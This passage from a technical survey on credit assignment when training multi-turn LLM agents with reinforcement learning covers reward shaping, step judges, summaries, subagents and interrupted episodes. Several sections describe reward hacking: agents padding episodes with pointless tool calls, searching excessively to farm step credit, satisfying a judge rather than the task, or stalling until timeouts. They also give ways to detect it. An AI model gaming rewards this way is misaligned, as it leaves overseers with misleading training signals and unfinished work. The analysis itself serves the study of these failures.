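Suppose the bug report in the median task already contains the faulty function. The agent fixes the function in its first call, needlessly lists the directory in its second, and says it is done in its third. A developer has added a bonus of 0.1 for every tool call that runs without an error. The table compares this bonus with two alternatives.

| Call | Bonus for a successful tool call | Same bonus, centred | Potential-based reward |
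|---|---|---|---|
| Write the fix | +0.1 | +0.033 | +0.5 |
| List the directory | +0.1 | +0.033 | 0 |
| Say it is done | 0 | −0.067 | −0.5 |
| Total | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The episode earns 1.2, including the final reward of 1. Without the pointless listing, it would earn only 1.1. If the harness allows 50 calls, the highest-scoring policy fixes the bug, lists the directory 48 times and then finishes, which earns 5.9. An agent that lists the directory 50 times and never fixes the bug earns 5, compared with 1.1 for one that fixes it without padding.

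Potential-based shaping avoids the problem. Tao and colleagues credit it to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) by Ng, Harada and Russell. The developer chooses a function $\Phi$ that measures progress in each state and adds its change to the reward:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

with $\Phi = 0$ once the episode is over. In the last column of the table, $\Phi$ is 0.5 while the fix is in place, and there is no discounting. Listing the directory earns nothing and only postpones the −0.5 that comes with finishing, so the agent has no reason to do it.

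Without discounting, the added rewards from call $t$ to the end sum to $-\Phi(s_t)$, because all the later terms cancel. This sum does not depend on the response at call $t$, so it works like a baseline and leaves the average policy-gradient update and the best policy unchanged.

Those guarantees require the trainer to count all the later shaping rewards and to remove the potential at the end. TRACE looks only three calls ahead and never takes back the reward for progress, so it also rewards making the answer predictable in episodes that end with a wrong answer. TRCA's reward for new progress has a fixed maximum per episode, which stops an agent from collecting more by repeating itself, but a policy could still gain reward by meeting more conditions while succeeding less often. Its other reward can be given again for the same observation, much like the naive bonus.

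This is also why such scores can help when every attempt fails. If the policy never succeeds, the true policy gradient of the success rate is zero, and potential-based shaping with full returns keeps it at zero on average. A score that consistently pushes the policy in some direction must therefore reward something other than success under the current policy. This may be worthwhile if finding the right document eventually leads to correct answers, but training then depends on the score being right.

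ProCAP places a different condition on its credits, which is that they average zero under the weights of the loss. If turn $t$ of episode $i$ has $n_{it}$ of the episode's $N_i$ response tokens and credit $q_{it}$, ProCAP subtracts

$$\mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_t n_{it}\,q_{it}$$

from every credit in the group. This weighting matches the episode-mean loss. As a result, a generous judge cannot raise the weight of every response at once, and a long episode does not gain influence just by having more turns to score.

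However, centred bonuses can still work against the goal. If all episodes in the group look like the one in the table and the three responses are equally long, the average bonus is 0.067. After subtracting it, the trainer still encourages the pointless listing and now discourages finishing. Whether ProCAP favours the right behaviour depends on its labels and rules.

Multipliers can change the goal too, even though they never reverse the sign of an episode's advantage. For example, suppose an action has no effect on success in a task that succeeds half the time, and the advantage is +0.5 for success and −0.5 for failure. If the teacher favours the action, AgentOPSD tends to raise its weight in successes and lower it in failures. With multipliers of 1.2 for successes and 0.8 for failures, the action's average advantage is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.1, so training encourages it because the teacher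 favours it.

### Testing the benefits and the risks

The strongest argument for step scores is that most episodes can fail at the start of training. Zhang and colleagues sampled episodes from Qwen2.5-1.5B on several long tasks and found that 96.5% failed and 85.6% of groups had no successes. They also found useful signals in 72.2% of the actions in failed episodes, but they counted any action that ran correctly as useful.

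TRCA's learning curves support the claim that it helps early in training. On ALFWorld tasks that involve placing two objects, TRCA reached 69.2% after 3,840 episodes, while GRPO reached 46.7% after 6,400. But TRCA also compares calls from similar states, so the gain may not come entirely from the rules. A more direct test would switch off the step scores only in groups where every attempt fails.

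The advantage shrinks by the end of training and against stronger baselines. With the same model, TRCA finished at 92.0% on ALFWorld and GraphGPO at 91.7%, a difference well within the variation between seeds. On WebShop, TRCA led 78.4% to 75.5%.

Judges make mistakes. When Zhong and colleagues tested theirs on 400 turns, it agreed with the reference labels 74.2% of the time. Another AI model had written those labels, so both models could make the same errors, and this test would miss them.

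How the trainer uses the judge's labels also matters. TRIAGE, the existing step-reward method that trailed GRPO in the 4-billion-parameter comparison described earlier, assigns each turn a single role, such as exploration or regression, and each role has a fixed credit. TRIAGE and ProCAP used the same judge model. On ClawGym, a set of office, technical and analysis tasks, the policy scored 51.3 before training, 49.9 with TRIAGE, 55.7 with GRPO and 57.3 with ProCAP. TRIAGE also showed the judge five later turns and weighted its credits differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ProCAP's separate labels or its centring.

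Yin and colleagues report the clearest sign of gaming. When they removed the extra penalty for turns cited only in failures, Qwen3-8B learned to search excessively without committing to an answer, and its score fell from 40.6% to 26.5%. They attribute this behavior to the model over-optimizing for the extra credit on cited turns. Removing all the comparisons between episodes lowered the score to 28.9%. Training with summaries and no step credit scored higher than both, at 32.1%, so the model's own citations helped only when they could be corrected using the outcomes of other episodes.

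Plotting the step scores next to success on held-out tasks can help detect this kind of failure. In ProCAP's training runs, the judge's average credit rose, from 0.266 to 0.430 for the 4-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, and the trained model also did better than the original on held-out tasks. If the credit had risen while success stayed flat or fell, the policy would probably have been learning what the judge scores highly rather than how to complete the tasks.

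Judging every turn also takes a lot of computation. ProCAP's judge is larger than either of the models it helped train, and each update uses 128 episodes. At 30 turns per episode, the judge must make 3,840 judgements before every update. A developer could use the same computation to run more episodes with outcome rewards, so a fair comparison should give GRPO the same total computation, as Li and colleagues did when they tested branching.

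## Summaries, memory and subagents

A harness for long tasks often makes its own model calls, for example to summarize a history that has grown too long, update the agent's notes, or get a report from a subagent that handles part of the task. The trainer treats the harness as part of the environment, but the model that answers these calls may be the policy itself. Assigning credit correctly therefore depends on which model answers and whether the trainer has a record of the call.

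### A test for model calls inside the harness

The trainer may record each such call and train on it as an action. Otherwise, either a frozen model answers the call, or the model in training answers it but the trainer leaves the call out of the training data.

By the earlier derivation, the update includes the call's gradient term in the first case, and that term is zero in the second. The third case is the only one where the update lacks a term it should have.

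The missing term can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose the harness requests a summary, and a later bug fix depends on an error message from early in the episode. The summary keeps the message with probability $k = 0.9$, and the model then fixes the bug with probability $f = 0.5$. Without the message it always fails, so the success rate is $kf$. Suppose also that a small change to the weights raises $f$ at a rate of 0.2 but lowers $k$ at a rate of 0.4, perhaps because the model writes more briefly. The success rate then changes at a rate of 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.02, but leaving out the second term gives +0.18.

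| Who writes the summary | True rate of change | Trainer's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training, recorded | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| A frozen model | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| The model in training, not recorded | −0.02 | +0.18 |

In the last row, the trainer keeps making a change that lowers the success rate. The environment also shifts as the weights change. After many updates, the summaries may keep the message only half the time, which makes the same task harder even though nobody has edited the harness. As the environment shifts, a critic's predictions and a list of tasks chosen for their difficulty go out of date.

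Developers can check for this by comparing the number of requests that reach the model server during one episode with the number in the log. They should also check which model each request names. If a harness normally sends summary requests to a cheaper model, but the proxy forwards every request to the policy, calls that should be frozen will be trained, and the deployed agent will use summaries from a model that took no part in training.

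### An episode with two summaries

*Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (Lu, Sun et al., 2025) trains the policy to write its own summaries. Its method, SUPO, appeared earlier as a baseline for Self-Credit. When the history reaches a set length, the harness adds an instruction to summarize it. The next prompt then contains only the original task and the summary.

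Suppose an agent searches a document collection for a scientist's name and makes 24 model calls, two of which produce summaries. The prompt after each summary no longer extends the previous prompt, so the two summaries split the episode into three training samples.

| Sample | Starts with | Responses it trains | Last response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task | Calls 1 to 10 | First summary |
| 2 | The task and the first summary | Calls 11 to 19 | Second summary |
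| 3 | The task and the second summary | Calls 20 to 24 | Final answer |

The first summary appears in two samples. The trainer adjusts its probability in sample 1, where it is a response, and masks it in sample 2, where it is part of the prompt.

Lu and colleagues prove that the exact policy gradient is the earlier sum over calls, including those that write summaries, grouped into these samples. All three samples receive the same final reward, and SUPO computes one advantage per episode, as recommended earlier for split episodes. Averaging over samples instead lowered its scores on two benchmarks by 4.0 and 5.6 percentage points.

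A summary affects the reward only through the calls that follow it, so its credit depends on how those calls turn out. Suppose that in four of eight episodes the first summary includes the name of the scientist's university, and three of those four succeed. In the other four, the summary omits the name, and one succeeds. With a baseline of 0.5, summaries with the name get an average advantage of +0.25 and the others get −0.25. Training therefore makes the model more likely to include the name, without any explicit signal that the name matters. The comparison is noisy because the outcome also depends on 14 later calls.

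The second summary has to keep the name too. If each summary keeps a needed fact 90% of the time, the fact remains after two summaries 81% of the time and after ten only 35%. A small improvement in summarizing can therefore have a large effect on long episodes.

In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the model learns to record in its summary where to resume the task. The agent has to count pairs of students in which the first is shorter than the second, comparing one pair at a time. Before training, its summary included the count so far, 28, and an instruction to continue with the remaining pairs, but didn't identify those pairs. After training, its summary included a count of 41 and the next pair to compare.

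SUPO's implementation departs slightly from the theorem. When a tool result takes the history over the limit, the harness discards that result and the response that requested it before prompting the model for a summary. The update therefore leaves out a response that the policy generated. This probably matters little for a search, since the agent can repeat it. It would be more serious for a file edit, because the file stays changed and the summary has no record of the edit.

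### Results from training with summaries

Lu and colleagues first tested SUPO on CodeGym, where an agent solves programming problems by calling prepared functions instead of writing code. With a 4,000-token window and up to seven summaries, SUPO solved 47.7% of the problems, while GRPO solved 44.5% with a single 32,000-token window. The difference is only four of the 128 test problems, but SUPO's window was one-eighth the size.

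On 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, SUPO scored 53.0% and GRPO 39.0%. SUPO could fill three windows of 64,000 tokens and made 19.2 tool calls per question, while GRPO had one window and made 6.7 calls. Much of the gain may come from having more room to search. Allowing more summaries at test time than in training raised SUPO's score to 60.0%.

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides a better control because it also trains an agent with a very long window. The paper's own method lets the agent choose what to compress. A `branch` action starts a separate context for a subtask, and a `return` action ends it and passes a short message back to the main thread. The harness then removes the branch's intermediate steps from the prompt. Both actions are ordinary responses, so the trainer records them, along with everything the model writes inside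 the branch.

The table gives success rates in per cent before and after reinforcement learning, all with the same 36-billion-parameter model.

| Agent | Context | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, GRPO | 32,000 tokens | 28.6 → 44.6 | 43.6 → 48.0 |
| Full history, GRPO | 327,000 tokens | 47.8 → 54.0 | 55.2 → 57.4 |
| Summaries, GRPO | Up to ten windows of 32,000 | 38.6 → 52.7 | 48.8 → 55.0 |
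| Folding, GRPO | Up to ten windows of 32,000 | 42.0 → 56.7 | 49.2 → 56.4 |
| Folding, with extra penalties | Up to ten windows of 32,000 | 42.0 → 62.0 | 49.2 → 58.0 |

Before training, the agent with summaries scored 9.2 points lower on BrowseComp-Plus than the long-window agent, which could keep the full history. After training, it scored only 1.3 points lower, so training recovered most of what summarizing had lost. A later version of the SUPO paper, *Beyond the Context Window*, also reports 48.0% for GRPO and 55.0% for SUPO on SWE-bench Verified. These scores and the numbers of tool calls match the table by Sun and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, so they probably come from the same runs and do not independently confirm the result.

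The extra penalties in the last row apply to tokens in the main thread once it fills more than half the window, to failed tool calls, and to branches that stray from their subtask in the opinion of a small judge model. The advantage of a token is

$$A = \frac{\text{clip}(R + Q,\, 0,\, 1) - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where $Q$ is the penalty and the clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. If half the episodes succeed, a straying branch in a successful episode has $Q = -0.2$ and gets +0.6 instead of +1. A main-thread token with $Q = -1$ gets −1, as if the episode had failed. In a failed episode $R$ is already 0, so the clip removes the penalty altogether. The penalties can therefore teach the model to prefer tidier successes, but they can't separate good from bad management in failures. Their benefit on BrowseComp-Plus, 5.3 points, is eight of 150 questions.

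The agents in these comparisons wrote their own summaries. *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a 30-billion-parameter summarizer on over 9,000 examples and freezes it before training the agents. An episode with $K$ summaries becomes $K + 1$ samples with the same advantage, but the policy isn't trained to write the summaries. It can still learn to reason from them and to collect evidence that the summarizer will keep. Adding summaries without training the agents improved scores on three web-search benchmarks by 4.5% on average, and reinforcement learning added a further 8.2%. The summarizer also points out gaps in the evidence and suggests next steps, so some of the benefit to the smaller agents (3 or 7 billion parameters) may come from the larger model's reasoning rather than the shorter history.

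Weak policies may gain little from these methods. *ACM* (2026), another paper on context management, reports a case study with a 4-billion-parameter model in which the benefit became measurable only once the policy could sustain long episodes on hard tasks.

### Whether summaries need their own credit

In *FoldAct*, Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) object to treating a summary like any other action. A summary determines the model's next input, so each update to the policy also changes the distribution of later prompts. They argue that this breaks the guarantee that the policy gradient is correct on average.

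Summaries don't make the policy gradient wrong if the trainer records them. The gradient's derivation allows any action to change later prompts, as when an agent opens one file rather than another. But PPO and GRPO assume that the distribution of prompts changes little during an update. A summary can strain this assumption because it replaces so much of the prompt at once, and that makes training more fragile.

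Shao and colleagues did observe instability. In their run without a remedy, responses became repetitive after step 50 and training collapsed at step 173. Their remedy is an extra loss that trains the model to respond to a summary as it would to the full history. This loss measures the difference between the model's two probability distributions, and training remained stable with it. Exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions each need several documents, was 29.5% with the extra loss and 26.7% without it, but there was no gain on PopQA's simpler questions.

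The remedy raised the time per training step from 98 to 934 seconds, and it requires the model to process the full history, which summaries are meant to avoid. It may not always be needed, since Lu and colleagues trained a model to write its own summaries without it, and the success rate of episodes with summaries rose during training.

Shao and colleagues are also concerned that summaries make up few of the tokens. If 10% of the tokens are in summaries, summaries get roughly 10% of the gradient. This weighting follows from the policy gradient, so it is not a bias, but it may make learning to summarize slow. FoldAct computes a separate loss for summaries and adds 0.2 to the reward of each summary used in a successful episode. Because the agent decides when to summarize, this bonus could also encourage unnecessary summaries.

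Several other methods give this part of the episode finer credit:

- *MemPO* (2026) gives every token the episode-level advantage and adds a second advantage for tokens that write memory.
- *ReSum* (2026), a different paper from the one by Wu, Li and colleagues, branches at summaries while the model reasons and compares the continuations. It reports 4% higher accuracy with 18.6% shorter responses.
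- *ECHO* (2026) builds each new context from selected earlier turns instead of one summary, and uses the record of which turns it selected to direct credit to them.

ECHO's record is useful because a summary blends many turns, which makes it hard to trace a later success to any one of them. But selection does not prove that a turn helped, just as citation did not in Self-Credit.

### Memory that the agent rewrites as it reads

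*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes compression further by replacing the memory at every step. The agent reads a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. Each model call receives the question, the current memory of up to 1,024 tokens and one chunk, and its response becomes the new memory. The last call receives only the question and the memory, and produces the answer.

No call contains the previous conversation, so a 60,000-token document produces about 13 separate conversations, 12 that update the memory and one that answers. The trainer computes one advantage from the answer, its reward minus the group's average, and assigns it to every token in all the conversations. An early update gets credit if the fact it stored is still in memory when the agent answers.

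The trained 7-billion-parameter model, whose window held 8,000 tokens, scored 81.25% on questions about 7,000-token documents and 71.88% at 3.5 million tokens. A model of the same size built for million-token windows scored 61.72% at 7,000 tokens and 0% at 896,000. Reading 3.5 million tokens takes about 700 updates, so a fact from the middle of the document has to survive about 350 of them. Even if lost facts caused the entire drop in score, each update would lose a needed fact well under 0.1% of the time.

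The conference version of *MemAgent* (2026) separates the effect of training from that of the reading procedure. In three tests, it hid short pieces of information in documents of 512,000 tokens. Using the procedure without reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 88.5% across these tests, but the 14-billion-parameter model averaged only 40.1%. With reinforcement learning, the averages were 96.6% and 98.2%. Episode-level credit was enough here, but the conditions were favourable because the chunks arrive in a fixed order whatever the model does. A bad memory update can lose information, but it cannot send the agent to the wrong website or break a file.

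In Forge, MiniMax treats managing the context as an explicit action whose effect is part of the state transition. The model's response is the action, and the harness replaces the context, just as it would run a command. If the response is a summary, the gradient is the same as in SUPO.

The same view covers rules that involve no model call. Suppose a harness deletes tool results once they are 20 turns old. The rule belongs to the environment and has no gradient, but the policy can learn to copy an important number into its reasoning before the deletion. MiniMax describes this anticipation as a goal of training, which lets the model retain what matters and ignore the rest. It also warns against managing context only after training, because the model then meets sudden context changes absent from its training data. MiniMax reports better performance with this approach but gives no comparison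 that isolates its effect.

### Notes that help a later task

All these memories start and end within one episode. If an agent carries notes from one task to the next, ordinary training doesn't reward it for writing good ones.

An agent might get two bug reports for the same repository, one per episode. While working on the first, it discovers that the tests run only with a certain option. It can use one more call to write a note about this. The note makes no difference to the first task, but the next episode starts with the agent's notes in its prompt.

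| | First task succeeds | Second task succeeds | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the note | 60% | 80% | 1.4 |
| Writes nothing | 60% | 50% | 1.1 |

If each task is its own episode, writing a note during the first task for use in the second has an average advantage of zero, because the first task succeeds equally often with and without the note. If the reward also penalizes extra calls, training discourages writing the note. The calls in the second episode get credit for using the note, so the model may learn to read notes well without learning to write them.

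The remedy is to treat the series of tasks as one long episode and give each call the sum of the rewards that follow it. If the model writes the note half the time, the baseline is 1.25, so writing the note gets an average advantage of +0.15 and writing nothing gets −0.15. The notes file is now an external memory within the episode, like the one Peshkin and colleagues gave their cart. Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a system to adapt quickly over several attempts at related tasks, uses the same construction.

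Using a series of tasks adds noise and takes more computation. If luck is independent across tasks, the 0.3 difference in total reward reaches two standard errors after about 80 series, or 160 tasks. If the note helps only with the last of ten tasks, the other nine rewards add noise, and reaching two standard errors takes about 420 series, or 4,200 tasks. If the note helps with all nine later tasks, the difference grows to 2.7, and a few series may be enough. Long series are therefore best for lessons that the agent will use repeatedly.

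Comparisons within a group also become harder to arrange. Every series in a group should contain the same tasks in the same order and start from its own copy of the same notes, because a shared file would break the independence that the baseline needs. The tasks in a series also have to run one after another, so adding processors won't make it finish sooner.

Testing the note directly takes less compute. The developer runs the second task several times with the note and several times without it, then uses the difference in success rate as a reward for the call that wrote the note. This is branching applied to memory, and it works only if the developer knows which later task the note should help with.

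Published work mostly trains memory in narrower settings. Lu and colleagues describe Memory-R1, which trains one model to add, change and delete entries in a memory bank and another to answer questions using those entries. They say it is unclear whether the method extends to agents that use tools over many turns.

### One reward for the whole team, or a trained coordinator

With subagents, the history branches. A main agent may ask three subagents to search different sources, and each starts from its own prompt and makes its own calls. Only their final reports return to the main agent's prompt. Xu and colleagues give the example of a recorded run in which the main agent starts one subagent and the harness compresses the history once. Polar's merging method rebuilds the run as separate samples because neither the subagent's calls nor those after the compression continue the original conversation.

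The gradient is a sum over calls, even when the subagents run in parallel, because the probability of each response depends only on the weights and that call's prompt. The simplest credit rule gives every branch the final reward, which makes the gradient estimate correct on average but noisy. If two subagents find the right facts and the third reports a wrong one that spoils the answer, all three get the same negative advantage.

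The number of calls makes this worse. If a coordinator makes 10 calls and each of its 20 subagents makes 30, subagents make over 98% of the calls. If all responses contribute equally, the 610 calls produce about 61 times as much noise as the coordinator's 10 alone, according to the earlier variance formula.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the alternative. The trainer updates only the coordinator. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier checkpoints, and their reports count as observations. Under the three-way test, this moves 600 calls from the first case to the second. The report's reasons are that the final outcome is weak evidence about any one subagent and that training everything together is unstable.

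In this set-up, the trainer must leave the subagents' calls out of the data because the subagents run on separate, frozen weights. If the live policy generated those calls, leaving them out would drop their terms from the gradient.

Freezing the subagents doesn't teach the coordinator to delegate. At first it may do everything itself, or start many subagents with pointless tasks. *Kimi K2.5* therefore uses the reward

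$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards starting subagents, the second rewards subtasks the subagents finish, and the third measures the quality of the result. Like the bonuses for successful tool calls discussed earlier, the first two terms could change the goal, so the trainer gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero.

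The trainer also limits an episode's critical steps, which measure how long the work takes when subagents run at the same time:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the coordinator takes in stage $t$, usually one, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number taken by subagent $i$. If three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps. Dividing the same 52 subagent steps into 17, 17 and 18 reduces the count to 19. Adding a fourth subagent with nothing useful to do doesn't change the count.

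On broad searches, the team scored 79.0% on a measure that combines the accuracy and completeness of the items found, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. These results support using a team, but they don't test the reasons for freezing the subagents, because the report does not compare frozen subagents with trained ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls Kimi K2.5 the only public industrial example in its collection that discloses training the coordinator with reinforcement learning, and says others could not reproduce it from the published details.

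Starting many subagents does not necessarily save time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as coordinators, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* attributes such differences to how well the coordinator divides the work and avoids waiting and repetition.

A frozen subagent can also be a different, larger model. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains a coordinator with 4 billion parameters to direct existing models with 20 and 30 billion. Training only the coordinator saves computation, but the coordinator can only learn to work around the subagents' weaknesses. For example, it might stop delegating calculations because one subagent often gets them wrong. If the developer later installs a better subagent, the coordinator will still avoid delegating calculations until it is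 trained further.

Context-Folding shows that training the branches can also work. Sun and colleagues trained the main thread and up to ten branches together, and both scores in the table rose. Their branches run one at a time and share the main thread's earlier context, so they are easier to coordinate than the up to 100 parallel subagents that *Kimi K2.5* uses. None of these studies compares frozen and trained subagents on the same task with the same model.

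### Several models in training at once

If the coordinator and the subagents have separate weights and both learn, each is part of the other's environment. A request from the coordinator that worked earlier in training may fail later because the subagent has changed.

Suppose a coordinator expects either short or detailed reports, and a subagent writes one or the other. The task succeeds 80% of the time when they match and 20% when they don't. The coordinator expects short reports with probability $x = 0.4$, and the subagent writes them with probability $y = 0.6$. The success rate is

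$$J(x, y) = 0.2 + 0.6\left[xy + (1-x)(1-y)\right] = 0.488$$

The coordinator does better by expecting short reports more often, while the subagent does better by writing detailed ones more often. If each adapts fully to the other's old behaviour, the coordinator always expects short reports, the subagent always writes detailed ones, and success falls to 20%. If the coordinator adapts first and the subagent then adapts to the new coordinator, they settle on short reports and succeed 80% of the time.

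With a shared reward and small enough steps, updating both models at once is ordinary gradient ascent on $J$, so each step increases $J$ unless the gradient is zero. The danger comes from large steps and old data. Training the models in turns is not always safer, as Wu, Lan and colleagues found when they trained their Engineer and Solver in long alternating phases. A reasonable starting point is to make frequent small updates with fresh episodes and regularly test each new model with saved versions of its partner.

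Methods from multi-agent reinforcement learning address the separate question of which agent should get credit. One method uses a central critic that receives every agent's prompt during training, while each agent acts only on its own. The critic can then predict the team's success before and after one agent's response.

Another method estimates how the result would change without one agent's contribution. Suppose three subagents send reports to a coordinator, which writes the answer. The trainer can remove one report, sample the answer several times, and compare the success rates with and without that report.

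| Reports in the prompt | Success rate | Credit for the missing report |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 80% | |
| Without A | 30% | +0.5 |
| Without B | 80% | 0 |
| Without C | 90% | −0.1 |

Each comparison takes only a few extra calls if the coordinator answers immediately, but almost a full episode if the coordinator would normally continue for another 50 calls.

Removing one report at a time also undervalues duplicates. If A and B both contain the crucial fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join the team. If the fact alone raises success by 50 points, A and B each get 25. Calculating the exact value requires considering every subset of agents. There are 8 subsets for three agents but more than a million for 20, so large teams need sampling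 or other approximations.

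## Interrupted episodes and a policy that changes during a run

The credit rules described so far need an outcome for every episode, and the policy-gradient derivation assumes that one version of the model wrote all the responses. Long tasks make both conditions harder to meet. According to MiniMax, an agent's episode can last from seconds to hours. The longer it runs, the more likely a timeout, crash or lost connection is to end it without a meaningful score. Many trainers also keep updating the model while slow episodes run, so the version that finishes a task may be much newer than the one that started it.

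### Whether a time limit belongs to the task

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a limit that is part of the task from one that the trainer imposes for convenience. If the limit is part of the task, running out of time is a real outcome, and the policy needs to know how much time is left. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns 1 for jumping into a trap and loses 1 for every further step it spends there. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, but an agent that doesn't know how much time remains cannot learn it.

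Suppose a coding product allows 50 calls per task. An episode that uses all 50 without finishing has failed, so a reward of 0 is correct. If the prompt contains the full history, the model can in principle count its calls. But if a summary replaces the history, it may omit the count. If the limit is in minutes, the time used depends on how busy the servers are, which the model cannot work out from the prompt. The harness can solve both problems by adding the number of remaining calls or minutes to each prompt.

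A cutoff that exists only in training is different, because the deployed agent would carry on. Pardo and colleagues replace the missing rewards with a critic's estimate of the value of the last state. With training episodes of only 200 steps, their method taught a simulated robot to hop for at least a million steps. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the same correction raised a walking robot's total reward by about 10% to 20%. These robots earn rewards throughout an episode, but a coding agent has usually earned nothing by the cutoff, so its whole return would come from the estimate.

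When a harness crashes, it matters whether the policy was responsible. The crash may happen because a server failed, or because the model ran a command that used up all the memory. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes logging a reason for every unsuccessful episode and excluding episodes that failed because of the environment, for example through file-system errors or container crashes.

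| What ended the episode | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|
| A limit that the deployed agent will also have | Score the episode normally and show the remaining budget in the prompt |
| A cutoff used only in training | Resume the episode later, or estimate the missing return |
| A harness crash | Count it as a failure if the model's response caused it, otherwise discard the episode |
| A network failure | Retry the request, and discard the episode if that fails |

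### What happens when the trainer discards episodes

In OpenForgeRL, Yu and colleagues limit each episode by clock time because some harnesses, including Codex, offer no limit on turns, and harnesses define a turn in different ways. They discard episodes that end in a timeout, crash or network failure, arguing that a correct beginning could otherwise receive a negative reward. They leave better credit assignment for partial episodes to future work.

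Discarding changes the goal of training. Let $F$ mean that an episode finishes and $S$ that it succeeds. For one task and a large group, with the finished episodes' average reward as the baseline, the average update is

$$P(F)\,\nabla_\theta P(S \mid F)$$

The trainer therefore raises the success rate among finished episodes rather than among all episodes.

Suppose an agent can patch a bug at once or reproduce it first. Training cuts off each episode after one hour, a limit the deployed agent will not have. The table shows the results of 100 episodes of each strategy.

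| | Patch at once | Reproduce the bug first |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds within the hour | 65 | 30 |
| Fails within the hour | 35 | 20 |
| Reaches the cutoff | 0 | 50, of which 45 would have succeeded |
| Success rate without a cutoff | 65% | 75% |
| Success rate if timeouts count as failures | 65% | 30% |
| Success rate if the trainer discards timeouts | 65% | 60% |
| Average return if a critic values each timeout at 0.9 | 65% | 75% |

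Reproducing the bug is the better strategy, but training discourages it whether the trainer scores timeouts as failures or discards them. Discarding them does less damage here. Using the critic's estimate ranks the strategies correctly as long as the critic values the unfinished episodes above 0.7. But the critic has no completed episodes longer than an hour to learn from, and GRPO has no critic.

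Discarding interrupted episodes also changes the mix of tasks. If 5% of episodes time out on short tasks and 60% on long ones, a batch that starts with equal numbers of each ends up with about 70% short tasks. Random failures have a similar effect. If each call has a 0.5% chance of a fatal connection error, about 90% of 20-call episodes survive, but only 37% of 200-call episodes do.

The bias can also favour long episodes. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks and gets stuck on the rest. If it submits a wrong patch when stuck, its success rate among finished episodes is 50%. If it reruns the tests until time runs out, those episodes are dropped from the count and the rate becomes 100%. A developer who discards timeouts should track the share of episodes that time out on each task, since a rise may mean that the model is learning to stall.

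### Filtering failures or penalizing them

*AgentCPM-Explore* (AgentCPM Team, 2026) recommends "filtering over attribution", which means dropping doubtful episodes instead of trying to work out which step was at fault. Its filters remove failures caused by slow or broken tools, failures caused by formatting errors, very short successes and very long failures. When the team removed either the formatting filter or the length filter, its 4-billion-parameter model got worse during training and its entropy collapsed. But the filters could also teach bad habits, because dropping short successes and long failures removes some of the pressure to finish quickly, and the model isn't penalized for formatting errors that lead to failure.

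Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, do the opposite. They end an episode with a reward of 0 if the agent makes a malformed or duplicate tool call, or runs out of turns or tokens. They tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 160 coding tasks. When the harness helped the model past malformed calls without a penalty, training collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks. With the penalties, success rose to 74.5% before starting to collapse at the 42nd pass. The software that parses tool calls was still repairing some malformed ones in that run. When Liu and colleagues also checked the model's raw output, success held at around 80% without collapsing.

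These experiments used different tasks and models, so they do not settle which approach is better. A malformed call is the model's own action, so the policy gradient should include it. The AgentCPM Team objects that an episode-level penalty also falls on the correct reasoning before the call. Penalizing only the malformed response would address both concerns.

### Retries

If a connection drops, the harness usually sends the same request again. In Agent Lightning v1.0, repeating a rollout-management request has the same effect as sending it once. This isn't possible for model calls, because a repeated call may produce a different response, so the trainer keeps only the last of several calls with identical prompts.

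That rule is harmless only if the reason for the retry is unrelated to what the model wrote, which isn't true of some network failures. If the harness times out requests after 60 seconds, it will cut off long responses more often than short ones, so the data will contain too few long responses.

If the harness retries because it rejected a malformed response, the update lacks the rejected call's term, as explained earlier. Suppose the harness allows two attempts at a tool call, the model gets the format wrong with probability $m = 0.1$ each time, and the episode succeeds half the time once a valid call goes through. The success rate is $0.5(1 - m^2)$, which at $m = 0.1$ falls at a rate of 0.1 per unit increase in $m$. With the average reward as the baseline, a trainer that keeps only the last call estimates this rate as 0.055. Its updates still discourage malformed calls, but at 55% of the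 correct strength.

A harness may send the same prompt more than once for reasons other than a network retry. In the earlier example of a harness that shows the model only the latest tool output, every failed fix leads to the same prompt. Keeping only the last call with that prompt would delete the failed attempts and keep the one that worked. Another harness might sample several responses to one prompt and use the best, which may not be the last. It is safer to give each request an identifier that only a network retry reuses, so the proxy can recognize retries without comparing prompts.

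### Several versions of the model in one episode

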